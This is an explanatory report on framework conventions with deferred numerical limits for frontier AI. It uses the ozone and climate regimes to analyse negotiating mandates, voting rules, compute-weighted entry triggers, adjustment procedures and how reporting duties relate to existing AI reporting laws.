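# Framework Treaties with Deferred Numerical Limits for Frontier AI

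## What a framework treaty is and what it leaves for later

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets aims, institutions and general duties, and leaves specific obligations to later instruments. Governments have used the form mainly for environmental problems. The ozone regime began with one in 1985 and the climate regime with one in 1992. In September 2026, Singapore raised the idea of a UN framework convention for artificial intelligence.

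A framework treaty on AI of this type would oblige states to meet regularly and to report on the most powerful systems that companies develop on their territory, but it would set no ceiling on anything. The missing ceiling is a deferred limit, meaning a binding quantitative limit that the first treaty leaves out and a later instrument is supposed to supply. A numbers-first treaty, by contrast, contains its quantitative limits from the day states sign it. The law does not guarantee that a deferred limit will ever be set, because that would take a further agreement, which each state could refuse. Past results are mixed. The ozone convention led to a phase-out of the chemicals concerned, while the climate convention led to binding limits that later lost much of their coverage.

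### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules and defines a treaty as any written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called.

Ivers's *From issue identification to entry into force* describes how governments usually negotiate environmental treaties. They set up an intergovernmental negotiating committee, a secretariat prepares the documents, and coalitions of states bargain, generally for a few years. The climate talks went faster. The UN General Assembly launched them in December 1990, and negotiators finished the text in May 1992.

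Adoption then fixes the wording. According to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, adoption normally requires the consent of the participating states, but a conference called for the purpose can adopt the text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not yet oblige anyone to carry out the text.

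Governments sign the treaty next. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature expresses willingness to continue with the process. It creates one immediate duty, to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to the treaty's terms when it ratifies. Between signature and ratification, a government has time to win approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

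Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty does not bind it until it enters into force. Most treaties among many states enter into force only after a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require that a certain category of states be among those ratifying. This condition is the entry trigger. The climate convention entered into force on 21 March 1994, the ninetieth day after the fiftieth ratification (United Nations, 1992). More than 150 governments had signed it by October 1992, but its terms bound none of them for another seventeen months. Waits vary widely. Ivers gives 18 months for the Convention on Biological Diversity and 12 years for the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

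A treaty in force binds only the states that consented to it, and states consent to each later agreement separately. Article 2 of the 1985 *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* requires parties to act in accordance with the convention and with those protocols in force to which they are party. Similarly, a state that ratifies an AI convention but stays out of a protocol capping the size of AI systems must submit the reports the convention requires, but is not bound by the cap, however many other states have accepted it.

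There is one narrow exception. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* recognizes that a treaty rule can come to bind states outside the treaty through international custom, meaning a general practice that states follow as law. A broad principle might become binding this way, but a numerical limit with a date attached is unlikely to, because it depends on terms that particular states negotiated.

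### What makes a treaty a framework convention

Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, found that framework treaties have no legal definition or set model but share common traits. Such a treaty states the objectives of the regime (the treaty and the institutions and later agreements around it), commits its parties to broad obligations, and creates a general system of governance. Parallel or later agreements set the detailed rules and specific targets.

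Two scholars at the Institute for Law & AI have built on her account. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, who favour a framework convention for AI that would also contain some specific duties, define the form by its two steps: underspecified obligations first, then protocols that specify them. They find three types of clause in a normal framework convention:

- A clause on objectives, which covers the convention and everything that grows out of it.
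- Clauses on broad commitments, for instance to take "measures" or to develop policies and strategies. These are vague, but they bind from the day the treaty enters into force.
- Clauses that create permanent bodies to coordinate the parties and to negotiate protocols.

Villalobos and Maas also classify framework conventions as law-making treaties, in which a state's duties do not depend on whether other states fulfill theirs. Under an AI convention of this kind, a government could not lawfully stop reporting merely because a rival had stopped.

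Many ordinary treaties contain the same clauses, and some conventions mix the two approaches. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed duties for transporting waste across borders, but its drafters had not agreed on liability for damage and left it to a later protocol. Villalobos and Maas take this example from Matz-Lück.

The most important permanent body is the conference of the parties, a regular meeting of the treaty's member states that can open negotiations and adopt new instruments. It usually meets every year or every two years, and a secretariat runs its affairs. A standing meeting can do more than the treaty specifies. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) describes how the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species created a standing committee in 1979, which later began recommending trade suspensions against persistent violators,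 although nothing in the treaty's text specifically authorizes this.

A protocol, as the term is used here, is a separate treaty that states negotiate under a convention and must ratify separately. The standard example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which followed the ozone convention. Most protocols are closed, meaning that only parties to the parent convention may join. According to WIPO's glossary, protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster. Matz-Lück is more sceptical. She argues that conventions and protocols are still subject to ordinary treaty law, so they are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. For deferred limits, her point is the stronger one, because a standing conference and agreed aims can save time on procedure but do not secure the consent of a state that objects to the proposed limit.

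Amendments and annexes can also carry later detail. An amendment directly changes the text of an existing agreement, according to a 1996 paper from the bodies of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). An annex is an attachment to a treaty, normally for technical material. The ozone convention started with two annexes, which InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties, lists as "Research and systematic observations" and "Information exchange".

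The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* says that an instrument's title normally has no overriding legal effect, though it may hint at what the parties intended. AI already has a treaty with "framework" in its title, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is chiefly about protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. GPPi (2026), a Berlin policy institute, records that it dates from May 2024 and opened for signature that September. Villalobos and Maas point out that it pays less attention to risks from more advanced models and makes exceptions for private actors, national security and activities before a system's deployment. States outside the Council of Europe that helped to draft it may sign, but any other outside state needs the unanimous consent of the existing parties to join. It is therefore a weak starting point for worldwide limits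 on the strongest systems.

### Why states defer, and what deferral promises

In 2010, after the Copenhagen climate summit had failed to produce a binding agreement, Bodansky and Diringer examined why international regimes so often develop in stages. One reason is that states take time to agree on the problem itself. When states adopted a convention on long-range air pollution in 1979, they disagreed about how serious acid rain was, so the treaty provided for monitoring and research instead of commitments. The results reduced the uncertainty, and protocols on particular pollutants followed. States may also want to try a policy voluntarily before they make it law, as they did with rules on exporting hazardous chemicals. They need room to revise in fields where the science keeps changing, and they need to trust an institution before they give it power over them.

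All of this explains how limits can follow, but does not show that they will. Bodansky and Diringer argue from selected cases, mostly of regimes that grew, and do not count the ones that stalled. Some regimes go backwards, and Bodansky and Diringer themselves write that "there is nothing inevitable about regime evolution" and that much depends on whether the political will to address a problem increases.

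Descriptions of framework conventions differ on how far they commit states to detailed rules later. Ivers describes a "general understanding" that states which sign a framework convention will later have to accept precise measures. The InforMEA entry *framework convention* describes a framework for adopting later agreements, which *can* provide the details. A definition quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) also allows the details and targets to come from "national legislation" instead of a protocol. Under that definition, a framework convention could do everything its drafters intended without ever producing an international numerical limit. An AI convention could, for example, leave each government to set its own ceiling, or none.

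### No limit, an aim, or a binding number

People use "target" in two senses when they describe the climate convention. Ivers writes that the United States kept targets out of the convention because it considered the economic cost too high while the science remained uncertain. That is correct in one sense, but in the other sense the convention does contain a target, because Article 4 refers to returning developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 levels.

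The 1985 ozone convention had no target in either sense. UNEP's *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists the convention's articles, which cover research, cooperation, the transmission of information, the conference of the parties, protocols and annexes. None of the headings concerns a limit on making or using any chemical.

The climate convention required developed countries to adopt measures to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to the 1990 level. It did not require them to reach that level, so a country that adopted measures but still emitted more than in 1990 had not broken the treaty for that reason alone. Bodansky and Diringer cite the clause as an example of hortatory language in a treaty, since it sets only an "aim". The clause does use 1990 emissions as a baseline, the measured past quantity from which a limit or cut is calculated.

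The remaining step is to set a binding number. Each party *shall* keep to a stated quantity by a stated date, and a party that exceeds it is in breach. The Montreal Protocol set such limits for ozone-depleting substances, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for greenhouse gas emissions.

An agreement's legal force is separate from its precision. Bodansky and Diringer note that the Ramsar Convention on wetlands is a treaty yet requires only their "wise use", while the World Bank's guidelines on foreign investment are not binding but contain very detailed rules for calculating compensation. An AI agreement could likewise set exact figures and be voluntary, or be a treaty so vague that every developer could do as it liked.

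### Frontier AI and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers build stronger ones. Villalobos and Maas use a wider term, "advanced AI", which also includes narrow systems that outperform people at one task, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Developers train a model by having computers process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal values. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, carry out about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A treaty could attach a duty or prohibition to a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training compute, or to a capability threshold, which is a tested level of ability, such as skill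 in cyber attack.

### Four questions for any deferred limit

Four questions establish how far a framework convention got towards real limits.

1. **Did states adopt a number?** It has to stand in a treaty or in an instrument with equal legal force, and in mandatory words. An aim does not count.
2. **Did the number enter into force?** Adoption only fixes the text, and a protocol can wait years for its entry trigger or never reach it.
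3. **Did it bind the largest producers?** For ozone these are the countries that made the chemicals, for climate the biggest emitters, and for AI the states where developers train frontier models. A trigger that counts ratifications ignores size, so fifty small producers could bring a limit into force among themselves and leave most of the activity untouched.
4. **Did states tighten it later?** A first number is often a compromise with the most reluctant government in the room. Bodansky and Diringer treat more stringent obligations as one way in which a regime deepens, and the question also catches the opposite case, where a limit lapses or loosens.

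The third question will often have a partial answer, which is useful to give because a limit that covers half of world production differs from one that covers a tenth. The four questions don't cover compliance, which is a separate matter and arises only once there is a limit. A government can ratify a limit and then exceed it, and Bodansky and Diringer count systems of review and dispute settlement among the things that make an agreement binding in practice.

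The 1992 climate convention, taken without its protocol, fails at the first question. It entered into force in less than two years and included a number from the start, but that number was only an aim. The convention's wide membership might make this failure easy to miss, but does not change it.

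## The legal steps from a convention to a binding number

A deferred limit passes through six steps: a negotiating mandate, talks, adoption, ratification, entry into force and later change. At some steps one government can block the limit for everyone, while at others it can only opt out itself. Negotiators largely decide which applies at each step when they write the first treaty, often years before anyone proposes a number.

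### The mandate and the talks

A negotiating mandate is a decision that opens talks on a new instrument and sets their subject and deadline. The mercury treaty had a clear mandate, which LaMotte, in a chapter of Martella and Grosko's *International Environmental Law* (2014), traces to 2001, when the governing council of the UN Environment Programme asked for studies of mercury pollution. In 2009 the council created a committee to negotiate a legally binding treaty for adoption in 2013, and states agreed on the text that January. The ozone negotiators worked from a 1985 resolution, and the climate negotiators from the 1995 Berlin Mandate.

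A reluctant state can fight the limit at this step, before any text is drafted. If the conference of the parties decides by consensus, one state can prevent talks from opening. It can also agree to talks but insist on a mandate that omits a deadline, the word "binding", or the activity it wants to protect. A mandate can also exclude countries. According to UNFCCC's *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996), a review of other treaties by the climate secretariat, the Berlin Mandate provided for new commitments by industrialised countries only. Limits on other countries were therefore outside the talks from the start.

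Once talks open, the rules make it hard to drop a proposal or adopt it quickly. Under the draft rules that UNFCCC circulated in 1997, any party can put an item on the provisional agenda, and unfinished items normally carry over to the next session. The same rules require two thirds of the parties to be present for any decision, and governments must receive the text of a protocol at least six months before the session that is to adopt it. The ozone convention has the same six-month rule.

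### Adoption by consensus or by vote

Article 9 of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, reprinted in *The Ozone Treaties* (2025), requires the parties to make every effort to reach consensus on a proposed amendment but allows a vote as a last resort. An amendment to the convention then needs three quarters of the parties present and voting, and an amendment to a protocol needs two thirds of that protocol's parties present and voting. Each party has one vote, and abstentions do not count.

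Article 8 allows the conference of the parties to adopt new protocols at a meeting but doesn't specify the majority required. That is left to the conference's rules of procedure, which Article 6 requires the parties to adopt by consensus. The parties can therefore vote on a first limit only after adopting a voting rule that none of them objects to.

The climate parties never agreed on a voting rule. Their draft rule 42, which UNFCCC published in 1996, is entirely in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Alternative A allows a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once all efforts at consensus have been exhausted, except on protocols, where negotiators still had to choose between consensus and a three-quarters majority. Alternative B requires consensus on all matters of substance except financial ones. The first two conferences of the parties could not choose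 between the alternatives and applied all the draft rules except rule 42.

Chen Chimutengwende of Zimbabwe, who presided over the second conference, then spent much of 1997 consulting ministers. He reported eight positions to the UNFCCC, ranging from consensus on everything to a simple two-thirds vote, with several kinds of double majority in between. He proposed a majority of either three quarters or seven eighths, the second meant to reassure states that feared being outvoted. The convention had 171 parties at the time. If all of them voted, 43 states could block a protocol under the three-quarters rule and 22 under the seven-eighths rule, whereas a single state could block one under consensus.

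Neither proposal ended the deadlock. SPREP, the environment programme of the Pacific island states, says in its guide to the climate talks that all decisions still require consensus because the parties could not agree on voting, and that the same rules govern the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. When the 2025 climate summit opened in Brazil, The Energy Mix, a news site, wrote that this gave every country a de facto veto and reported that the head of Greenpeace International had called for majority voting.

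The strength of that veto is open to argument. Chimutengwende concluded from his consultations that consensus "does not mean unanimity", which would let a chair declare agreement over a lone objection. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) criticises other scholars for accepting the stricter reading while rarely questioning its legal basis. But a chair who overrides a large state at adoption still needs that state to ratify the treaty, and may have made ratification less likely.

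States adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without using the ozone convention's voting clause. The convention did not yet have the twenty ratifications it needed, so it had no working conference of the parties, and a separate diplomatic conference adopted the text. Later meetings could have voted, but the UNFCCC review found that up to 1996 the Montreal parties had decided every matter by consensus, as members of most other treaties with voting clauses ordinarily did. A voting clause probably has its effect during the bargaining, because a government that knows it can lose a vote has a reason to settle for concessions, whereas under the climate rules it can wait.

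### Ratification

At ratification, an objector can normally block the limit only on its own territory.

A state usually cannot ratify the treaty and leave out the number. Article 18 of the Montreal Protocol forbids reservations, which are declarations by which a state excludes part of a treaty for itself. Scott (2018), in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, reports that most modern environmental treaties forbid reservations to their main provisions. A state also does not get better terms by waiting, because Article 17 of the protocol requires one that joins late to meet immediately the obligations then in force for the founding members, apart from the special terms for developing countries.

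### Entry triggers

An entry trigger can give one state's refusal much wider effect if it weighs ratifications as well as counting them.

The ozone convention supplies a default for its protocols: entry into force on the ninetieth day after the eleventh ratification. The negotiators in Montreal kept the number and added a weight. As printed in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), Article 16 set a start date of 1 January 1989, provided that two conditions were met (besides the convention itself having its twenty ratifications):

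- at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified;
- together they represented at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986.

If the conditions were not met in time, the protocol would take effect ninety days after they were met. A state or united bloc with more than a third of 1986 consumption could therefore delay the protocol on its own.

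Mexico was the first to deposit its ratification of the protocol, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later. Luxembourg and Portugal deposited theirs on 17 October, bringing the total above eleven. On 16 December the European Economic Community and seven of its members deposited their instruments together. By the end of the year 29 states and the Community had ratified, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. The protocol took effect on schedule.

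Kyoto's trigger had the same two parts with different figures. The protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries counted only towards the first condition. The United States accounted for about 36% of the industrialised countries' 1990 total and Russia for about 17%.

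The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, could enter into force only if the industrialised countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States stayed out, the remaining countries could reach at most 64%. Without Russia as well, they could reach only 47%, even if every other industrialised country ratified, so Russia could decide the outcome alone. The treaty text does not mention this power, and Russia would not have had it if the United States had ratified, because the others would then have reached 83% without Russia. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, after Russia ratified.

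In general, a state with a share *s* of the measured activity can block any trigger set higher than 1 − *s*. Each state that stays out reduces the combined share the remaining states can reach, which can give a mid-sized producer a veto.

### The same arithmetic for AI

Computing power is a natural measure of size for AI. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset in the United States and about 15% in China, leaving about 10% for all other countries. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity, describes early 2025, and assigns machines to the country where they are located, not to the company that uses them. Applied to possible triggers, the shares give the following results.

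| Trigger | Without the United States (25% left) | Without China (85% left) | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ratifications, no weight | Can enter into force | Can enter into force | Nobody |
| 20% of computing power | Can enter into force | Can enter into force | Nobody, but China if the United States stays out |
| 55%, Kyoto's figure | Cannot | Can enter into force | United States |
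| Two thirds, Montreal's figure | Cannot | Can enter into force | United States |
| 90% | Cannot | Cannot | United States and China |

Only large errors in the data could change the middle rows. With a two-thirds threshold, the United States keeps its veto as long as it has more than a third of the total, and China would need to more than double its share to gain one.

Copying either of the two famous triggers would therefore give the United States, but not China, the power to block an AI protocol, and China has an obvious reason to object. Raising the figure to 90% would give both a veto, but it would also leave almost no room for other states to stay out, since the United States and China together only just reach 90%. A simpler way to treat the two alike is to require ratification by every state above a certain share, say 10%.

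Simply counting ratifications would avoid vetoes and bring a limit into force sooner, but without the United States and China that limit would cover about a tenth of the computing power. A veto for the largest holder ensures that the limit covers that holder when it takes effect, but not if the holder later withdraws. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty does not end merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer members than it needed to enter into force.

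The trigger also needs a baseline year. Montreal used 1986 and Kyoto 1990. Montreal's text refers to "estimated" consumption, so its negotiators did not need exact figures. Both baseline years had already passed when states signed, so no government could increase its weight by building more during the talks. An AI treaty would need a fixed year for the same reason. Because the AI industry is building quickly, the choice of year could decide who has a veto, and a country catching up could object to a year that suited the leader.

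### Changing a number that is already in force

States bound by a limit may later want to tighten it. The ozone treaties contain three procedures for change, which differ considerably in how they treat an unwilling state.

An amendment to a protocol needs its own ratification, even after two thirds of the parties have voted for it. Unless the protocol sets another number, the amendment takes effect only when two thirds of the parties have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have. The UNFCCC review notes that this can leave some states under the amended treaty and others under the old one.

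When an annex changes, silence counts as consent rather than refusal. Under Article 10 of the ozone convention, a new or altered annex binds every party after six months unless the party objects in writing. Scott calls this tacit amendment and finds it in many environmental treaties. It works faster because a government has to act to stay out. But the ozone convention limits annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters, and the climate convention has a similar restriction, so parties could not have used an annex to either one to cap national emissions. The whaling convention gives its commission broader power. The commission can set rules on protected species and hunting seasons by a three-quarters vote, and these bind all members that do not object in time.

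Montreal's Article 2(9) goes further. It allows adjustments, which are changes to existing limits that bind all parties without a new ratification. In the 1987 text, as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed it, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Expert panels review the science, the technology and the economics, and the parties assess the limits at least every four years from 1990.
2. A proposal to change the limits goes to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
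3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided that they represent at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN formally circulates the decision.

| Route | Vote if consensus fails | A party that does nothing | A party that objects |
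|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to an ozone protocol | Two thirds | Not bound | Not bound |
| Annex to an ozone protocol | Two thirds | Bound after six months | Not bound |
| Whaling rules | Three quarters | Bound | Not bound |
| Montreal adjustment | Two thirds, with a second condition | Bound after six months | Bound |

In 1987, the second condition for adjustments was support from countries accounting for half of total consumption, which gave more weight to those that used the most chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced this condition with a double majority, so a decision now needs most of the developing countries covered by the protocol's special terms and most of the other parties.

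The London meeting that agreed this amendment in June 1990 also adopted adjustments, which tightened limits on chemicals that the protocol already covered. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the adjustments entered into force for every party at once on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment added new chemicals and a fund for developing countries. Each state had to ratify it, because an adjustment cannot extend the treaty to something new.

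That boundary was less clear at first. The 1987 text allowed the parties to add chemicals under the convention's amendment procedure, but also provided that a decision to add one would take effect once two thirds had voted for it. The London Amendment deleted the two-thirds provision. States were willing to let a majority tighten limits they had already accepted, but not add new chemicals.

States have nonetheless adjusted the protocol more often than they have amended it. The current text in *The Ozone Treaties* lists adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 and amendments at five. In 1987 states agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, from mid-1998. The adjusted text requires industrialised countries to end consumption from January 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential.

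The 1987 protocol also set a 50% cut that would apply unless the parties decided otherwise by a two-thirds vote, with the majority representing at least two thirds of consumption. Opponents therefore needed a large majority to stop the cut, and supporters only had to block that majority. With a deferred limit, it is normally the supporters who must assemble a majority. Negotiators who doubt that a later conference will agree on a number could write a provisional one into the first treaty and require a vote to remove it, although the treaty would then no longer be a pure framework.

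A conference of the parties cannot give itself a power like the one in Article 2(9) if the treaty does not grant it. Scott describes how the parties to the Basel Convention tried in 1994 to use a decision alone to ban exports of hazardous waste from richer to poorer countries. Some doubted that a conference could change the parties' obligations in this way. In 1995 the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment, which did not enter into force until December 2019.

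### Whether binding votes keep states away

A government that ratifies a treaty with an adjustment clause agrees to be bound even if a meeting of foreign delegates later replaces the number its parliament approved with a stricter one. A cautious state may therefore refuse to join a treaty it might have joined under ordinary amendment rules. If that state is a large producer, its absence may outweigh the benefit of faster changes.

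Scott argues that such procedures adapt the principle of consent without abandoning it, since a state agrees to the procedure when it ratifies the convention. This settles whether an adjustment is lawful, but a government that understands the clause can still refuse to ratify.

A better reply is that the clause is narrow. Adjustments apply only to substances the treaty already controls, they follow a scientific review, and the parties must try to reach consensus before voting. A state can also leave, but it can give notice only once the protocol has bound it for four years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. An adjustment normally becomes binding six months after it is circulated, so even a long-standing member that gives notice on the day of circulation would be bound by the new limit for about half a year.

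The record is mixed on whether states readily accept binding votes. Twenty-nine states and the European Community ratified the Montreal Protocol, including the clause, within sixteen months of its signature. But the protocol also restricted trade with non-members, so those ratifications do not show that governments were comfortable with the clause. According to Scott, no other environmental treaty had copied it by 2018, and more treaties would have binding votes if states found them easy to accept. Bodansky and Diringer also note that governments base their trust in an institution on its track record, which a new AI body would lack.

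For AI, the voting rule would probably determine which states object. If Montreal's original rule were applied to computing power instead of chemical consumption, any stricter limit would need the support of states with at least half of the total. On the shares above, the United States could block any adjustment alone, but China could not. Under the double majority of 1990, each would have a single vote and neither could stop a change alone. The United States would have good reason to refuse the second rule, and China has little reason to like either. Negotiators could require both countries to agree, as with the entry trigger, but either could then keep the limit at its initial level.

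## What reporting duties contribute before any limit exists

A framework convention usually obliges its members to report long before any protocol limits what they do. Supporters of this approach expect the reports to make a numerical limit possible later. The reports did help under the climate convention, because the Kyoto Protocol used figures from them. But in the ozone regime, governments agreed to halve CFC consumption before collecting the official data.

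### From a report to a number

A report can lead to a limit through five links:

1. Governments agree on definitions, such as whether a recycled chemical counts as newly produced.
2. They collect comparable data, using the same methods for the same period.
3. They choose a past year for the baseline.
4. Experts whom the main governments trust assess how much harm the activity does and how far a cut would reduce it.
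5. The parties apply a number to the baseline, for example a 50% cut.

Any of these can fail, but governments have the most reason to distort the baseline. If a country consumed 100,000 tonnes of a chemical in the baseline year but reports 120,000, a 50% cut allows it 60,000 tonnes, which is a cut of only 40% from its true consumption. The choice of year matters too. GAO's *International Environment* (1992), a study of eight treaties by the US Congress's audit office, says a 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides let each country choose 1987 or any earlier year, to give credit to those that had already reduced their emissions. The United States chose 1978. UNFCCC notes that, as a safeguard, a country that chose an earlier year still had to keep its average emissions for 1987 to 1995 at or below the 1987 level.

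Even complete data and a trusted assessment do not oblige a government to accept a numerical limit. Some limits also need no baseline. A cap on a country's total computing power, set as a share of past use, would require knowing national totals, but a ceiling on the training compute of any single AI model would not.

### How Europe measured sulphur

The full chain worked best for European air pollution. EMEP, a joint European monitoring programme, tracked how sulphur crossed borders. It already existed when governments signed the 1979 air pollution convention, which built on it. According to UNFCCC, EMEP's steering body was open to all members of the convention, so a state could help oversee the measurements without having accepted any limit.

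The measurements later shaped the limits. For the 1994 sulphur protocol, scientists worked out the critical load for each part of Europe, meaning the most sulphur that can fall there without significant harm. They then used models of how pollution travels to find the cuts that would keep deposits below that load, and economic models to find the cheapest combination of cuts. Negotiators started from these results and agreed on ceilings that required cuts of 0 to 80% from 1980 levels by 2000, depending on the country.

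States had not needed this much detail to agree on a first number, since a 1985 protocol required each party to cut emissions by at least 30%. The modelling gave them a way to justify different limits for different countries.

AI has no accepted equivalent of a critical load. No scientific body has established an amount of training compute below which serious harm cannot occur, so better reports on compute would not supply the fourth link.

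### Ozone data that arrived after the limit

The ozone convention's duties on research and information were not yet binding when negotiators chose the first numerical limit, in the Montreal Protocol. States adopted the protocol a year before the convention entered into force on 22 September 1988. The negotiators could agree on the limit without exact data because it was a percentage.

The Montreal conference asked for a meeting of experts to harmonise the figures on production, imports and exports, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989). The experts first met in March 1988. By the end of that year, 70 countries and the European Economic Community had reported their data.

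In May and June 1988, UNEP sent each government that had not replied an estimate of its country's consumption and said it would treat the figure as correct unless the government objected by 30 August. This gave a world total of about 1.14 million tonnes for 1986. The countries that had ratified accounted for 83% of that total, well above the two thirds required for the protocol to enter into force. Without the estimates, a government might have delayed the protocol by not replying.

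Governments continued to dispute definitions after the protocol took effect. Some thought it required a figure for each chemical, while others thought a total for each group was enough, and they could not agree on how far to protect commercial secrets. The reporting periods also did not match the limits, because the first limits ran from July to June while the reporting duty followed calendar years. UNEP recorded in 1992 that very few parties had reported for the periods to which the limits applied.

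Many reports were missing or incomplete. UNEP's *Report of the Third Meeting of the Implementation Committee* (1992) gives the position in April 1992, by which time the protocol had been in force for more than three years:

| Year the data describe | Complete reports, developing countries on special terms | Complete reports, all other parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 (the baseline) | 15 of 37 | 28 of 37 |
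| 1989 | 6 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| 1990 | 8 of 28 | 24 of 36 |

China and Italy were among the countries without complete baseline data. Some countries lacked trained customs staff, and GAO found that customs records often did not distinguish one chemical from another. Importers also withheld figures as confidential.

Gaps in reporting were a bigger problem for judging individual countries than for estimating the world total. GAO found that in October 1990 only 29 of the 65 parties had filed complete baseline data, but those 29 accounted for 85% of world consumption. A country that did not report could escape scrutiny. In 1993 UNEP stated that every party that had reported was complying with the limits, and listed seven industrialised or similar parties, including Russia and Italy, that had not yet shown that they were complying.

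Pressure and money gradually brought in more reports. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, counted 51 developing countries whose baseline data were overdue in 1994. That year the parties decided to cut off funding to countries that failed to report a baseline within a year of having their national programmes approved. When the protocol's compliance committee recommended that Mauritania lose its special status as a developing country, the missing data arrived within days. However, the committee pursued only missing figures, not doubtful ones, and Victor found that no party had formally challenged the accuracy of another's data by the end of 1995.

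A framework convention for AI would start without most of this leverage. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could threaten to withdraw money and a ten-year grace period because the protocol already had a fund and limits. A convention without limits offers no grace period to withdraw, and unless it has a fund, its parties can do little more than publish the names of states that have not reported.

Reporting under other treaties was often worse. GAO found that 25 of 104 parties to the convention on trade in endangered species had filed their 1989 reports by the deadline. For the main convention on pollution from ships, the figure was 13 of 57. The nitrogen oxides protocol had the best record among the pollution treaties, with 16 of 17 parties supplying baselines before it entered into force. They supplied them in reports they already owed under the 1979 air pollution convention, which is good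 evidence that reporting under a parent treaty can provide baselines for a later protocol. But these parties were mostly European states with working administrations, and none was a developing country.

### Climate inventories on two timetables

The climate convention requires all parties to compile national inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions by source and the amounts that forests and other sinks remove. Article 12 gave industrialised countries six months from the treaty's entry into force to send a first report. Developing countries had three years from either that date or when funding became available, and the least developed could report whenever they chose. China joined the convention in 1993 and submitted its first report in 2004.

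Victor considered early climate reporting relatively complete but thought the quality and comparability of the data were a larger problem. A greenhouse gas inventory has to combine estimates for fuel, farming, industry and land, whereas CFCs came from a limited number of chemical plants.

The reports were still good enough to use in the Kyoto Protocol. Article 25, which sets the conditions for the protocol's entry into force, defines the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions as the amounts they had communicated in their first national reports under the convention. The convention's reporting duty therefore supplied a figure that the protocol depended on.

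Comparing the climate and ozone regimes shows that the order of data and limits does little to determine whether limits last. Climate negotiators had a working reporting system before they agreed on binding numbers, but the climate limits lost coverage. The ozone limits lasted and tightened, although negotiators had no such system when they agreed on them. Good data help governments write and apply a limit, but probably do much less to make them want one.

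### What AI developers already report

Four schemes now collect information on frontier AI. In all of them companies report, whereas under a treaty states would report to one another.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Main content | Status in late November 2026 | Use as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers to the European Commission | Models that reach a compute threshold | Applies since August 2025 | Partial |
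| California's SB 53 | Large developers to the public and the state | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers to a state office and the public | Safety frameworks, incidents and risk summaries | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
| OECD framework for the G7 Hiroshima code | Volunteering companies to the OECD, which publishes the answers | Risk management practices | Launched in February 2025 | None |

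The EU scheme comes closest to a baseline. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show this, according to the text reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, so the Commission receives evidence about the training compute of individual models. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, but a list of names would not tell other governments how much compute each model took. The Act covers only models that companies bring to the European market, so the baseline could omit a model that a laboratory in California or Beijing keeps for its own use.

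California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, according to a comparison of state laws in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will add independent audits from the start of 2027.

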